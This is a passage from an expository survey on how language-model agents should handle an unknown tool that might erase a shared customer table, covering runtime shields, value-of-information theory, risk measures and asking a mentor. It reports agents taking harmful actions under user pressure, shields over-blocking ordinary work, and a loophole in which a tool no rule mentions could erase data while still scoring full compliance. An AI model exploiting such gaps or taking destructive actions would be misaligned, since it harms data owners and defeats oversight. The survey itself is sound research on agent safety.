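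MENTOR also uses a language model while the agent works, to turn requests and written responses into facts that the rules can use. With GPT-4.1 in this role, the Qwen3 agent succeeded in all three runs on 80% of another set of tasks. With any of five open models not specially trained for the role, it did so on at most 7%.

MENTOR needs a list of the tools and their arguments, and a manual that covers them. If no rule concerns sync_records, a call to it counts as a step in which none of the events named in the rules occurred. Such a step can't break a rule like "no booking until a distance check", so MENTOR would normally allow the call.

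### Checking each call with a solver

Agent-C, from Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has much the same gap. Its developers write rules such as "before looking up an order, confirm that the user owns it". The rules can refer to earlier calls and to the current contents of a database, which Agent-C reads through functions that the tools' developers supply. When the model generates a call, a solver checks whether the run could still satisfy every rule if the call were made. If not, Agent-C discards the call and makes the model try again.

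This check is weaker than a safety game because it requires only that some acceptable continuation exists, while a winning region requires safety whatever the environment does. An untested backup would pass this check because the restore might work.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench's simulated customer service tasks. On the airline tasks, Agent-C raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules from 70% to 100%. The share of tasks Claude completed within the rules rose slightly, from 42% to 43.5%. The researchers also wrote 17 retail scenarios in which a user pressed for something forbidden. Claude took the harmful action in 29% of these without Agent-C and in none with it.

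The score of 100% follows largely from the design, because it measures compliance with the rules that Agent-C enforces. It doesn't measure whether those rules match the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a set of rules from the retail policy, and a Qwen3-8B agent scored the same with these as with the hand-written ones. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one policy and one agent. Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data while the agent is working, which wouldn't be true of a customer table that colleagues are editing.

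If the model repeatedly fails to produce a permitted call, Agent-C calls a special tool that records an error. The proof that Agent-C works counts this call as compliant because no rule mentions the tool. That is harmless for a tool that only records an error, but if no rule mentioned sync_records, an agent could use it to erase the customer table and still score 100% for compliance. An operator could prevent this by refusing every tool that no rule mentions, but that would bring back the conservative model and its ban on calling sync_records.

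### Predicting trouble from past runs

A shield can also estimate how likely a violation is. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) makes this estimate using recorded runs. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no facts that define the state, such as whether a stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen, and marks certain combinations as unsafe. ProbGuard counts how often past runs moved from each state to each other state. It uses these counts to calculate the probability that the current run will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

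In simulated household tasks, an agent running GPT-4o mini behaved unsafely in 40.6% of runs and completed 59.4% of tasks. When ProbGuard stopped the agent whenever the estimated probability of staying safe fell below 0.9, unsafe runs fell to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of tasks. Warning the agent and letting it reconsider was a better compromise, with 14.1% unsafe runs and 47.7% of tasks completed.

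The program also monitored a simulated self-driving car, which was not controlled by a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, with no false alarms in safe scenarios. At 0.7, it warned up to 38.7 seconds ahead but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so the extra time is of little use.

Wang and colleagues built each model from only 30 runs. They calculate that the strongest guarantee for the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. They say they wanted to see whether the warnings were useful with little data, not to certify the models. They also acknowledge that the guarantee covers errors in the estimated probabilities but not an important fact that the expert left out. ProbGuard doesn't update its model while the agent is working, though they list this as future work.

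Past runs that never called sync_records contain no evidence about it. Suppose ProbGuard has 30 runs of ten steps each, and the customer table stayed intact in all of them. To avoid treating unseen events as impossible, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every move between states that the expert considers possible. With three states, it estimates the probability of losing the table at the next step as 1/(300 + 3), or about 0.3%. The model records moves between states, not the calls that caused them, so the estimate would be the same whether the agent was about to run a search or call sync_records. An expert could add the proposed call to the description of the state, but ProbGuard would still have no runs to learn its risk from.

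### When shields block too much

A shield can also leave an agent unable to do its job. Anand and colleagues tested AgentSpec, which enforces fixed rules, in one of the business-travel tasks. It blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy instead, and 5 runs ended with no flight. DynaGuard, which has a language model judge each call, blocked 50 calls in a row in another task, including harmless searches, because the judge had misread the manual. MENTOR's suggestions are meant to prevent this, although Llama 3.1 sometimes ignored them and kept repeating the blocked call.

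*SiLR* (2026) points out that a strict shield, which allows a call only if the resulting state is safe, can also block a recovery that takes several steps. If three tables were damaged, the shield would block restoring the first because the other two would still be damaged. SiLR instead simulates each proposed call one step ahead and judges the result by degree, so a partial repair can pass. But the simulator needs a model of what the call does, and nobody knows what sync_records does.

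In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) add that a coarse model can make a shield so restrictive that the agent never finds its best policy. Their shield, which they tested on a two-player version of Snake, uses probabilities and looks only a limited number of steps ahead. It blocks an action if its risk exceeds that of the safest available action by more than a set threshold, so the agent always has at least one action left. In the customer table example, the agent guesses that sync_records carries a 2% risk, while working by hand carries none. A threshold of one percentage point would therefore block sync_records, and a threshold of three would allow it. As with a harm budget, the decision depends on the agent's guess.

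A better model would allow a less restrictive shield. Könighofer and colleagues cite work by Pranger and others that corrects an incomplete model while the system runs and periodically builds a new shield from the corrected model. For sync_records, however, the most direct way to correct the model would be to make the call the shield forbids.

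## The value of information when the test can do harm

Calling sync_records would show an agent what the tool does, but it might also erase the customer table. The agent can use decision theory to assign a value to what it would learn and weigh that against the risk of losing the table.

### What an answer is worth

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed the idea of the value of information in a 1961 textbook, and Ronald Howard in a 1966 paper. To calculate it, one compares the result the agent can expect from its best choice now with the result it could expect if it learned the answer before choosing.

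With p = 0.02, calling sync_records is worth −40.8, so an agent that can learn nothing more should work by hand, which is worth 0. If someone told the agent what the tool does, it would call the tool in the 98% of cases where that is safe and work by hand otherwise, for an average payoff of 0.98 × 40 = 39.2. The information is therefore worth getting if doing so lowers the agent's payoff by less than 39.2, and asking the tool's owner lowers it by only 10.

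In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof. For sync_records, the proof fits in a small table, where each entry is the probability of a result multiplied by the payoff of an action if that result is true.

| | Tool is harmless | Tool is destructive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
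| Call the tool | +39.2 | −80 | −40.8 |
| Work by hand | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that chooses now has to pick one row, and the best row total is 0. If it learns the result first, it can pick the best entry in each column, and those entries add up to 39.2. Picking the best entry in each column can't give less than the best single row, and it gives more if different results call for different actions. This holds for any number of actions and results.

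Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Torsell shows that Frank Ramsey had earlier written a version of Good's argument in an unpublished two-page note, and that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

The value of partial information depends on what else the agent can do. Suppose it can read the tool's change log for free, and the log looks alarming for 90% of destructive tools and 10% of harmless ones. A reassuring log would lower p from 2% to about 0.23%, and an alarming one would raise it to about 16%. If the agent has nobody to ask, reading the log is worth about 27, because a reassuring log makes the call worthwhile. If it can ask the owner, reading the log adds less than 1, because asking is already worth 29.2.

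### A test that changes what it tests

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms states a premise that Good's proof leaves implicit. The experiment must not affect the state of the world in any relevant way, and the agent must have the same options afterwards as before. Skyrms gives a counterexample from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry but uses it up by lighting it to check that it is dry.

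A test call to sync_records violates the premise in the same way. If the tool is destructive, the agent finds out by overwriting the table. Working by hand afterwards is no better than calling, so both entries in the "destructive" column are now −80. The best entries then add up to 39.2 − 80 = −40.8. An agent that treated the test as a harmless observation would value it at 39.2 and make the call, overestimating its value by 80, the expected harm.

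The theory needs only a small repair. The net value of a test is

Σ P(y) V(after result y) − V(now) − c,

where P(y) is the probability of result y, V is the value of the best choice available at that point, and c is the direct cost of the test. The first V has to describe the world as the test leaves it. For a question to the owner, the world is the same before and after, so the formula reduces to the ordinary one. For a call that might erase something, the agent needs to estimate the damage before it can estimate the value of the information, so the formula doesn't spare it from judging the tool in advance.

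*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) distinguishes three ways for an agent to improve its evidence: acquiring what is missing, putting existing evidence into a more useful form, and probing a system to see how it responds. For sync_records, these might be asking the owner, comparing the working copy with the shared table, and making a test call, which is the only one of the three that risks an overwrite.

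Just looking at something can also use it up. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) mention a quick test that destroys the only sample, preventing a more conclusive analysis later. A software equivalent would be a tool that displays a one-time access code and then cancels it. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) finds that work on when language-model agents should explore, ask or stop has neglected such cases. In that work, getting information may take time, money or effort, "but it never removes an option."

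Good's proof also assumes that the agent is certain to respond properly to the evidence. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a worm that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* argues that an agent with realistic doubts about how it will update its beliefs can be rationally required to refuse free, relevant information. The worm is less far-fetched for language models than for people, because an unknown tool's response may contain hidden instructions that the model follows.

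### When to ask, call or work by hand

The best action for one batch of records depends on p. Calling sync_records is worth 40(1 − p) − 4,000p = 40 − 4,040p. Asking the owner is worth 30(1 − p) − 10p = 30 − 40p. Working by hand is worth 0 whatever the tool does.

Asking is better than calling when 30 − 40p > 40 − 4,040p, which simplifies to 4,000p > 10, or p above 0.25%. In general, the agent should ask rather than call when the expected harm, pL, exceeds the loss from asking, c. Asking is also better than working by hand as long as p is below 75%. If the agent can't ask, calling is better than working by hand only when p is below 40/4,040, or about 1%.

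| Probability that the tool is destructive | Best choice if the owner can answer | Best choice if nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | Call | Call |
| 0.25% to about 1% | Ask | Call |
| About 1% to 75% | Ask | Work by hand |
| Above 75% | Work by hand | Work by hand |

At an estimate of 2%, the decision to ask is fairly robust to error, unlike the limit set by a harm budget. Asking would still be right if the agent's estimate were almost eight times too high or thirty-seven times too low. That margin is reassuring when p is little more than a guess, but only if the agent has somebody to ask. If it has nobody to ask, the nearest threshold is 1%, and an error by a factor of two could reverse the decision.

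The calculation changes if the agent will need the tool again. Suppose it expects n batches and stops calling the tool if the first call does damage. Calling is then worth 40n(1 − p) − 4,000p, which is better than working by hand when p is below 40n/(40n + 4,000). This threshold is about 9% for ten batches and 50% for a hundred. At p = 0.02, the first call is worthwhile on average if the agent expects at least three batches.

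The threshold between asking and calling stays at 0.25% however many batches there are, because both actions reveal the same fact and so bring the same future benefits. They differ only in expected loss, which is 10 for asking and 4,000p, from possible harm, for calling. More future batches therefore make it more worthwhile to learn what a tool does, but they don't favor calling it over asking a person who could answer.

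The higher thresholds also depend on the agent noticing the damage. If it sees only "sync complete", it may keep calling a destructive tool and erase whatever colleagues have entered since the last call. If each call caused a fresh loss of 4,000, every call would be worth −40.8 at p = 0.02, and the threshold would fall back to about 1%. Expected value also adds gains and losses that may belong to different people. Here, the agent's user saves work on a hundred batches, while everyone who relies on the table bears the loss.

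### Keeping the option open

If a tool's owner is away today but back tomorrow, an agent can test the tool now or wait and ask. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar choice, whether to develop a natural area when its future value is uncertain and development can't be undone. Claude Henry independently described the same problem that year as an "irreversibility effect". When better information is coming, a reversible choice has an extra benefit because the decision-maker can still act on that information. Comparing only the expected payoffs of developing and preserving leaves out this benefit, and so favours irreversible choices too often. This is true even if the decision-maker isn't averse to risk.

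Suppose p is 0.5%, so that a single call is worth 19.8. If the only alternative is to work by hand, the agent should call. But if the owner will explain the tool tomorrow for free, waiting is worth 0.995 × 40 = 39.8 before subtracting the loss from a day's delay. This is 20 more than calling now, so the agent should wait if that loss is less than 20.

This also limits the 50% threshold for a hundred batches, which assumed that the agent would never have another way to find out. At p = 0.02, calling straight away is worth 3,840. Doing one batch by hand and then asking the owner is worth 99 × 39.2 − 10 = 3,870.8, so the agent should wait. But if the owner would be away for two batches, waiting would be worth less than calling straight away. At p = 0.1, the agent should be willing to do up to ten batches by hand while it waits.

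Arrow and Fisher's argument is strongest when information arrives whether or not one acts. If calling sync_records is the only way to learn what it does, waiting has no such benefit. For the argument to favor waiting, an agent would need some reason to expect an answer, such as an owner who usually replies within a day.

### The average of the worst cases

An expected value of 3,840 can hide a 2% chance of losing the table, and many people would want an agent to give that chance more weight. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does this by averaging only the worst outcomes. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

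CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_γ(Z) dγ.

Z is the total payoff, α is the share of cases to average, and VaR_γ is the smallest payoff z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least γ.

For a single call to sync_records at p = 0.02, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 2% in which the agent loses 4,000 and another 3% in which it gains 40. Their average is (0.02 × −4,000 + 0.03 × 40)/0.05 = −1,576. The same calculation gives 14 for asking and 0 for working by hand, so an agent that maximised CVaR at 5% would ask, as would one that maximised expected value.

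Another way to calculate CVaR is to imagine an adversary who can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/α, provided the probabilities still add up to 1. When α is 5%, the adversary can multiply by up to 20 and so raises the chance of an overwrite from 2% to 40%. The expected value is then 0.4 × −4,000 + 0.6 × 40 = −1,576, the same as before. Considering only the worst 5% of outcomes therefore has the same effect as treating an unlikely danger as 20 times as likely as it is.

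Rigter and colleagues apply this to an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in and also faces chance events within that environment. In their example of an automated taxi service, the agent is uncertain about traffic conditions on a new day, and the timing of traffic lights is a matter of chance. Earlier methods generally guarded against one or the other. Rigter and colleagues prove that CVaR of the total payoff covers both, with the adversary dividing its factor of 1/α between them.

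So far, all the uncertainty in the sync_records example is about the tool, so the adversary applies the whole factor of 20 to p. Now suppose there is a 20% probability that the tool has a bug, and that a buggy tool overwrites the table in one call out of ten. The chance of an overwrite is still 2%. The adversary can raise the probability of a bug fivefold, to 100%, and the probability of an overwrite given a bug fourfold, to 40%, which together use the full factor of 20. The CVaR is again −1,576. A method that considered only the worst 5% of possible tools, and averaged the results for each, would give −364 and miss most of the danger.

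Rigter and colleagues plan several steps ahead by including the agent's history in the state, so that a plan accounts for what the agent will learn along the way. They treat planning as a game between the agent and the adversary, and track how much of the factor remains. The game is too large to solve exactly, so they use tree search to sample promising moves. Their method clearly outperformed simpler ones in two test domains.

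An agent can apply CVaR once to a whole run or afresh at each step, and both have drawbacks. *Risk-sensitive safety specifications for stochastic systems using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2019) explains that a policy that is optimal for the whole run at the start need not look optimal later, so an agent might abandon a careful plan partway through. Re-applying CVaR at each step while taking later evaluations into account avoids this. But *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) finds that an agent of this kind ignores how much bad luck it has already had, and evaluates repeated, identical choices more and more negatively. An agent that averages over the worst 5% of outcomes at each step would in effect treat a constant 0.1% risk per call as 2%.

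### Why caution can lower the value of an answer

Finding out what a tool does is sometimes worth less to a cautious agent than to a less cautious one. The next table shows how much a free and certain answer about sync_records would be worth to an agent that maximises expected value and to one that maximises CVaR at 5%.

| Probability that the tool is destructive | Value to the expected-value agent | Value to the CVaR agent |
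|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 1.6 | 32 |
| 0.5% | 20 | 36 |
| 2% | 39.2 | 24 |
| 5% | 38 | 0 |

When the tool has a 0.04% chance of being destructive, both agents would call it if they couldn't ask. The answer protects them from a rare loss, which matters more to the cautious CVaR agent. At 2%, neither would call the tool, so the answer can only bring them a gain, which matters less to the CVaR agent because it focuses on bad outcomes. At 5%, the answer has no value to the CVaR agent, because the tool is always destructive in the worst 5% of cases and the agent would work by hand with or without the answer.

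*Effects of Risk Aversion on the Value of Information* proves the same pattern for people with risk-averse utility functions who must accept or reject an investment. The more risk-averse of two people values information less if both would reject the investment without it. If both would accept, the more risk-averse one values perfect information more, but not necessarily partial information. *The Effect of Risk Aversion on the Expected Value of Perfect Information* reaches a similar conclusion for a class of projects that, like calling sync_records at p = 0.02, yield no gain on average.

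Medical tests give a clear reason for the pattern. Bleichrodt, Crainich and colleagues (2020), in *Risk aversion and the value of diagnostic tests*, consider a treatment that helps sick patients and harms healthy ones. When the disease is rare, untested patients go without treatment. A test then improves the worst outcome, an untreated illness, and narrows the gap between good and bad results. When the disease is common, untested patients all take the treatment, and a test only spares the healthy ones its side effects. This improves the best outcome and widens the gap, which risk-averse patients dislike. The value of the test therefore rises with risk aversion for rare diseases and falls with it for common ones. (If relief from uncertainty counts as a benefit in itself, the value always rises with risk aversion. An agent's developers would have little reason to count that.)

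Some cautious agents would even refuse free information. Campbell-Moore and Salow discuss a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which an agent gives extra weight to its worst outcomes, for example by squaring the probability of getting at least a given amount. Suppose such an agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets and can choose between a certain $1,000 and a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. The agent values the gamble at 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000, or about $990, so it takes the certain $1,000.

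Now suppose someone offers to tell the agent whether the ticket is among the first 11. If it is, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2,000, or about $1,653, and the agent switches to it. If it isn't, both choices pay $1,000. Accepting the information therefore amounts to taking the gamble, so the agent prefers not to know. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if this kind of caution is rational, avoiding evidence can be reasonable even for someone who only wants accurate beliefs. They leave open whether to accept that conclusion or give up the caution.

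A company also has to be careful when comparing the value of information across its agents. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two common measures, the increase in expected utility and the most one should pay for the information. The two always rank sources of information in the same order for risk-neutral decision-makers, but they may not for others, even if every department uses the same utility function. For a cautious company deciding which unknown tools to investigate first, the most it should pay is probably the better measure, because it can be compared directly with other spending.

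### Caution that rules out learning

A cautious enough agent will never learn anything. As α approaches zero, CVaR becomes the worst possible outcome, and no call to sync_records is acceptable unless the agent is certain that the tool is harmless. Critics of cautious exploration usually have this kind of case in mind. In the example, an agent that considers only the worst outcome also wouldn't ask the owner, because if the tool turns out to be destructive, asking leaves it 10 worse off than working by hand from the start. An agent that maximises CVaR at 5% stops asking once p is above 3.75%, while one that maximises expected value stops only once p is above 75%.

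This is a good objection to maximising CVaR over every kind of loss in each decision separately. Safe exploration isn't meant to prevent the loss of 10 on an unhelpful question. A designer could limit the CVaR of harm alone and let the agent maximise its expected payoff among the options within that limit. Neither asking nor working by hand does harm, so the agent would ask at 2% and still ask at 50%.

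It also helps to judge many small decisions together. If p is 10%, the worst 5% of outcomes from a single question average −10, so the cautious agent refuses to ask. But if it meets 1,000 unrelated tools like this and asks about each, it gains 26,000 on average, and even the worst 5% of totals average about 25,200. An agent that never asked would give up an almost certain gain. Judging the decisions together doesn't justify calling the tools, because each call at p = 10% is worth −364 on average, and a thousand calls would almost certainly lead to a large loss.

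The value lost by banning test calls therefore depends on the alternatives. At p = 0.02, the ban loses nothing if the owner can answer. It gives up an expected 3,840 if nobody can answer, the agent has a hundred batches to process, and it would notice any damage. In that situation, a developer who still wants to forbid the call has to argue that a 2% chance of losing the table outweighs a hundred batches of saved work. That may well be right for a company whose customers depend on the table, but the reason would have to be how bad the loss is, not the uncertainty alone.

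Robots that explore dangerous places face the same choice, because two routes may look equally informative while one is more likely to end the mission. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) studies this problem by keeping the robot's beliefs, sensors, risk estimates and possible routes fixed, and changing only how the planner trades information against risk. This helps distinguish an agent that misjudges a danger from one that judges it correctly but accepts too much risk.

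### What language-model agents do with explicit odds

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) tested whether language models can make such trade-offs when gathering information reduces the reward. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, published in February, they gave a model explicit probabilities for the facts it couldn't see. Their simplest task has three boxes, one of which contains a prize. The model can commit to a box or first open one to check, which multiplies the final reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to commit to the most likely box if its probability of containing the prize is above γ, and otherwise to check that box.

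Ding and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 100 such problems. When the prompt included the probabilities and the model had time to reason before answering, it followed the best policy in 94% of cases. This fell to 23% without the probabilities, and to 20% with the probabilities but no reasoning. The model could therefore do the calculation, but it needed both the probabilities and time to reason.

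In their second task, the model answered factual questions either from memory or after a search, which discounted the reward. The model was so overconfident that the researchers first corrected its confidence estimates using past results, which cut the average calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. Given the corrected estimate for each question, the model adjusted its searches to the size of the discount much better, but the reward rose only slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293.

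The third task comes closest to trying out a tool. The agent had to read a data file whose format it didn't know. It could run small tests that each revealed one feature of the format, or guess the format and run code based on that guess. Each test or code run discounted the reward, at rates that varied from problem to problem. A much smaller model estimated the likely format from the file's name. After reinforcement learning without these estimates, the agent always tested first, even when running the code would have discounted the reward less. After training with them, it varied its approach with the discount rates, and its average reward was 0.268 instead of 0.259.

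*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) applied the classical formula to the questions a model asks users. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and proposes several questions. For each, it predicts the possible answers and how they would change its probabilities. It asks the question with the highest value of information minus cost, and acts when no question is worth its cost.

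Dong and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash guess one of 100 animals, diagnose one of 15 diseases, recommend flights and shop online. The models scored 10 for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a correct animal, and usually lost 0.01 or 0.05 for each question they asked. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned only the alternatives for each task. In one example, a rule that stopped at 90% confidence would have given the wrong diagnosis, but the method kept questioning the patient past that point.

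The method did worse when the penalty for asking a question was higher. On the guessing and diagnosis tasks with Gemini, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points at a penalty of 0.05 per question, but trailed by 0.90 at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, which was worse than asking no questions. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diseases than for animals. An agent that overestimates what it will learn asks too many questions, and the same error would lead it to test a dangerous tool too many times.

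Neither study includes a test that does harm. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, checking a box or running code only reduces a reward that can't fall below zero, so the agent can't end up worse off than if it had done nothing. For Dong and colleagues, a question takes the user some effort but changes nothing else. Their "high-stakes" diagnosis task offers a larger reward for a correct diagnosis but has no penalty for a wrong one, which earns nothing. Both studies therefore satisfy Good's premise, except that testing isn't free.

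It is encouraging that a model given reasonable probabilities and costs can often decide sensibly whether to look further. But the results don't show that it would give proper weight to a 2% chance of losing 4,000, or recognize that a test call is an action with its own consequences. Always testing first earned the agent good rewards in the file task, but doing the same with sync_records would put the customer table at risk every time.

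A direct experiment would not be hard to build. Researchers could give an agent the payoffs for sync_records in a simulated company, vary p from task to task, and check whether the agent switches from calling to asking near 0.25%. They could then remove the owner, so that the agent cannot ask, and check whether it switches from calling to working by hand near 1%, and whether that threshold rises towards 50% when the agent has a hundred batches ahead of it. An agent that ignored the harm a test call can do would keep calling at values of p well above all three thresholds.

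## Asking for help instead of testing

To decide whether to test a tool or ask about it, an agent needs to estimate the probability that the tool is destructive, but it may have no evidence for an estimate. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics describes the *Heaven or Hell* problem, in which an agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which.

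Suppose Heaven gives a reward of 1 per step, Hell gives 0, and the agent picks the first action with probability q. Over T steps, it falls short of the best possible total by (1 − q)T on average if the first action is the good one, and by qT if the second is. At least one of these is T/2 or more, so no learner can guarantee a good result without help. More practice wouldn't change this, because the agent can only learn which action is good by choosing one, and it can't undo the choice.

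The sync_records example is milder. The agent can avoid the choice by working by hand, and an overwritten table is a single loss of 4,000. But if the tool is harmless, an agent that always works by hand gives up 40 on every batch, and it won't learn that the tool is harmless unless it makes the call or somebody tells it.

### Fifty tools at 2% each

An agent that tries many unknown tools can face a high risk of disaster even if it estimates each tool's risk accurately. If 50 tools each have an independent 2% chance of being destructive and the agent tries them all, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The expected harm from trying them all is 4,000, whereas asking about every tool would lower the payoff by 500. For each tool, asking is better than calling whenever the expected harm pL exceeds c. To keep the total chance of a disaster at 1%, the risk from each tool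 would have to be about 0.02%.

Making each test safer isn't enough if the number of tests grows just as fast. An agent that tests 100 tools, each with a 1% chance of disaster, has about a 63% chance of causing at least one. The chance is about the same for 1,000 tools at 0.1% each.

In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues build this calculation into the agent's goal. The payoff at each step is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, which is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. At each step it can act or query a *mentor*, who shows it what they would do in the same situation. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The agent never sees the payoffs, because in practice one can see whether a catastrophe happened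 but not how likely it was.

### Why occasional questions can fail

A mentor alone doesn't solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an agent asks for help on an ever smaller share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof places situations on a line from 0 to 1 and cuts it into equal sections. Each section has its own safe action, and knowing the safe action in one section reveals nothing about the others. The wrong action is slightly risky in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges. Suppose the agent takes a million steps, the line has 30,000 sections, and the agent can ask 1,000 questions. It must then guess in at least 29,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. If risk changes with distance at the rate L = 1, each wrong guess carries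 a risk of at most 1 in 60,000, but the chance of a catastrophe over a million steps is still about 98%.

The same would be true of a company with thousands of tools, each with its own quirk. The agent would have to ask about each new tool, no matter how many answers it had already collected.

### Learning the mentor's pattern

The agent can do better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern. For example, if the mentor approves every transfer below some limit, the answers narrow down where the limit is. The positive result requires the *policy class*, the set of policies the mentor might be following, to be learnable in a standard sense. One sufficient condition is a finite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner. A finite *VC dimension* is also sufficient if situations don't bunch together too narrowly. The VC dimension is the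 size of the largest set of situations for which the class allows every combination of answers.

The agent must also be able to transfer what it learns between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization* and define it as

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

Here μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation s, πᵐ(s) is the mentor's action in s, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between two situations. If the agent does in s what the mentor would do in s′, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L times that distance from what it would be if the agent took the mentor's action for s. Without an assumption like this, a learnable policy class isn't enough to make catastrophe avoidable.

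Their algorithm continually updates its estimate of the mentor's policy and uses it to propose an action. If the mentor has never shown it that action in a situation within distance ε of the current one, it asks for help. The agent makes few mistakes because the mentor's policy is learnable, and each mistake adds a risk of at most Lε because the agent asks in unfamiliar situations. With a suitable ε, both the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks approach zero as the number of steps grows.

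The 2025 paper extends this to MDPs with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

- A standard learner sees the right answer after every step. To manage with fewer answers, it asks at random on a fraction k/T of the steps and learns only from those. This multiplies the bound on its regret by T/k.
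- Adding the check for unfamiliar situations turns this learner into one that avoids catastrophe.
- A learner that avoids catastrophe in every problem of this kind also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an MDP, with no change to the algorithm. Its shortfall over T steps is at most T + 1 times the bound on its catastrophe regret.

The last step works because an agent that rarely departs from the mentor's actions in any important way ends up in much the same states as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's run with a separate run by the mentor from the same starting point. If the mentor reached Heaven and the agent fell into Hell, the agent's regret would be T − 1, however well it behaved afterwards. Under some earlier definitions of regret, this agent would count as a success because it could not have done better once it was in Hell.

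### How many questions the bound allows

Regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Because the exponent is below 1, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls toward zero as T grows, but very slowly when n is large. The next table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dimensions | Share of a million steps on which the agent may ask | Steps before the share falls to 10% |
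|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 10 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The agent needs an answer near every situation it might meet, and the number of answers needed to cover a space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These are upper bounds, so an agent might manage with fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and that data collected beforehand could improve the bounds considerably.

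### Advisors and pessimistic agents

Two earlier results do not need a distance between situations. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the agent can let an advisor act for a step while it watches. The advisor must never enter a *trap*, a state that permanently destroys value, and must choose a best action with at least some small probability. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. It takes an action on its own only if the advisor might have taken that action under every hypothesis still on the list.

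Suppose sync_records is either harmless or destructive. If the advisor calls it even once, the agent can rule out that it is destructive, because this advisor would never call a destructive tool. If the advisor works by hand, the agent learns less. An advisor who uses a harmless tool half the time might still do three batches by hand, and after watching that, the agent would raise its probability that the tool is destructive from 2% to about 14%.

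Kosoy proves that the agent's average reward approaches the best possible, even if the advisor's doesn't. The number of delegations grows as the fourth root of the planning horizon (about 32 for a million steps), multiplied by factors that rise with the number of hypotheses and actions. But the proof requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and an agent that reads text will hardly ever see exactly the same state twice.

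*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can consider every environment a computer could simulate. The agent selects its most probable world models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It defers to a mentor when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would do clearly better. Over time, its policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and its chance of asking approaches zero. If β is high enough, then with high probability the agent will never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even a disaster that nobody thought to specify.

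The choice of β can determine whether the agent asks for help before calling an unknown tool. If an agent considers sync_records 98% likely to be harmless, then with β = 0.95 the harmless model alone covers the required share of its beliefs. The agent ignores the destructive possibility and calls the tool without asking. With β = 0.99, it has to include the destructive model as well, and it won't make the call on its own. An agent that is "95% pessimistic" may therefore be less cautious than its designer expects. The agent is also an idealisation, because nobody can compute its beliefs over so many models.

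### A mentor who knows the tool

All these results depend on the mentor being safe. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that it may be better not to build an application that has no mentor who is almost always safe. The owner of the sync_records tool would qualify as such a mentor, but agents usually ask whoever is using them, and that person may never have heard of the tool.

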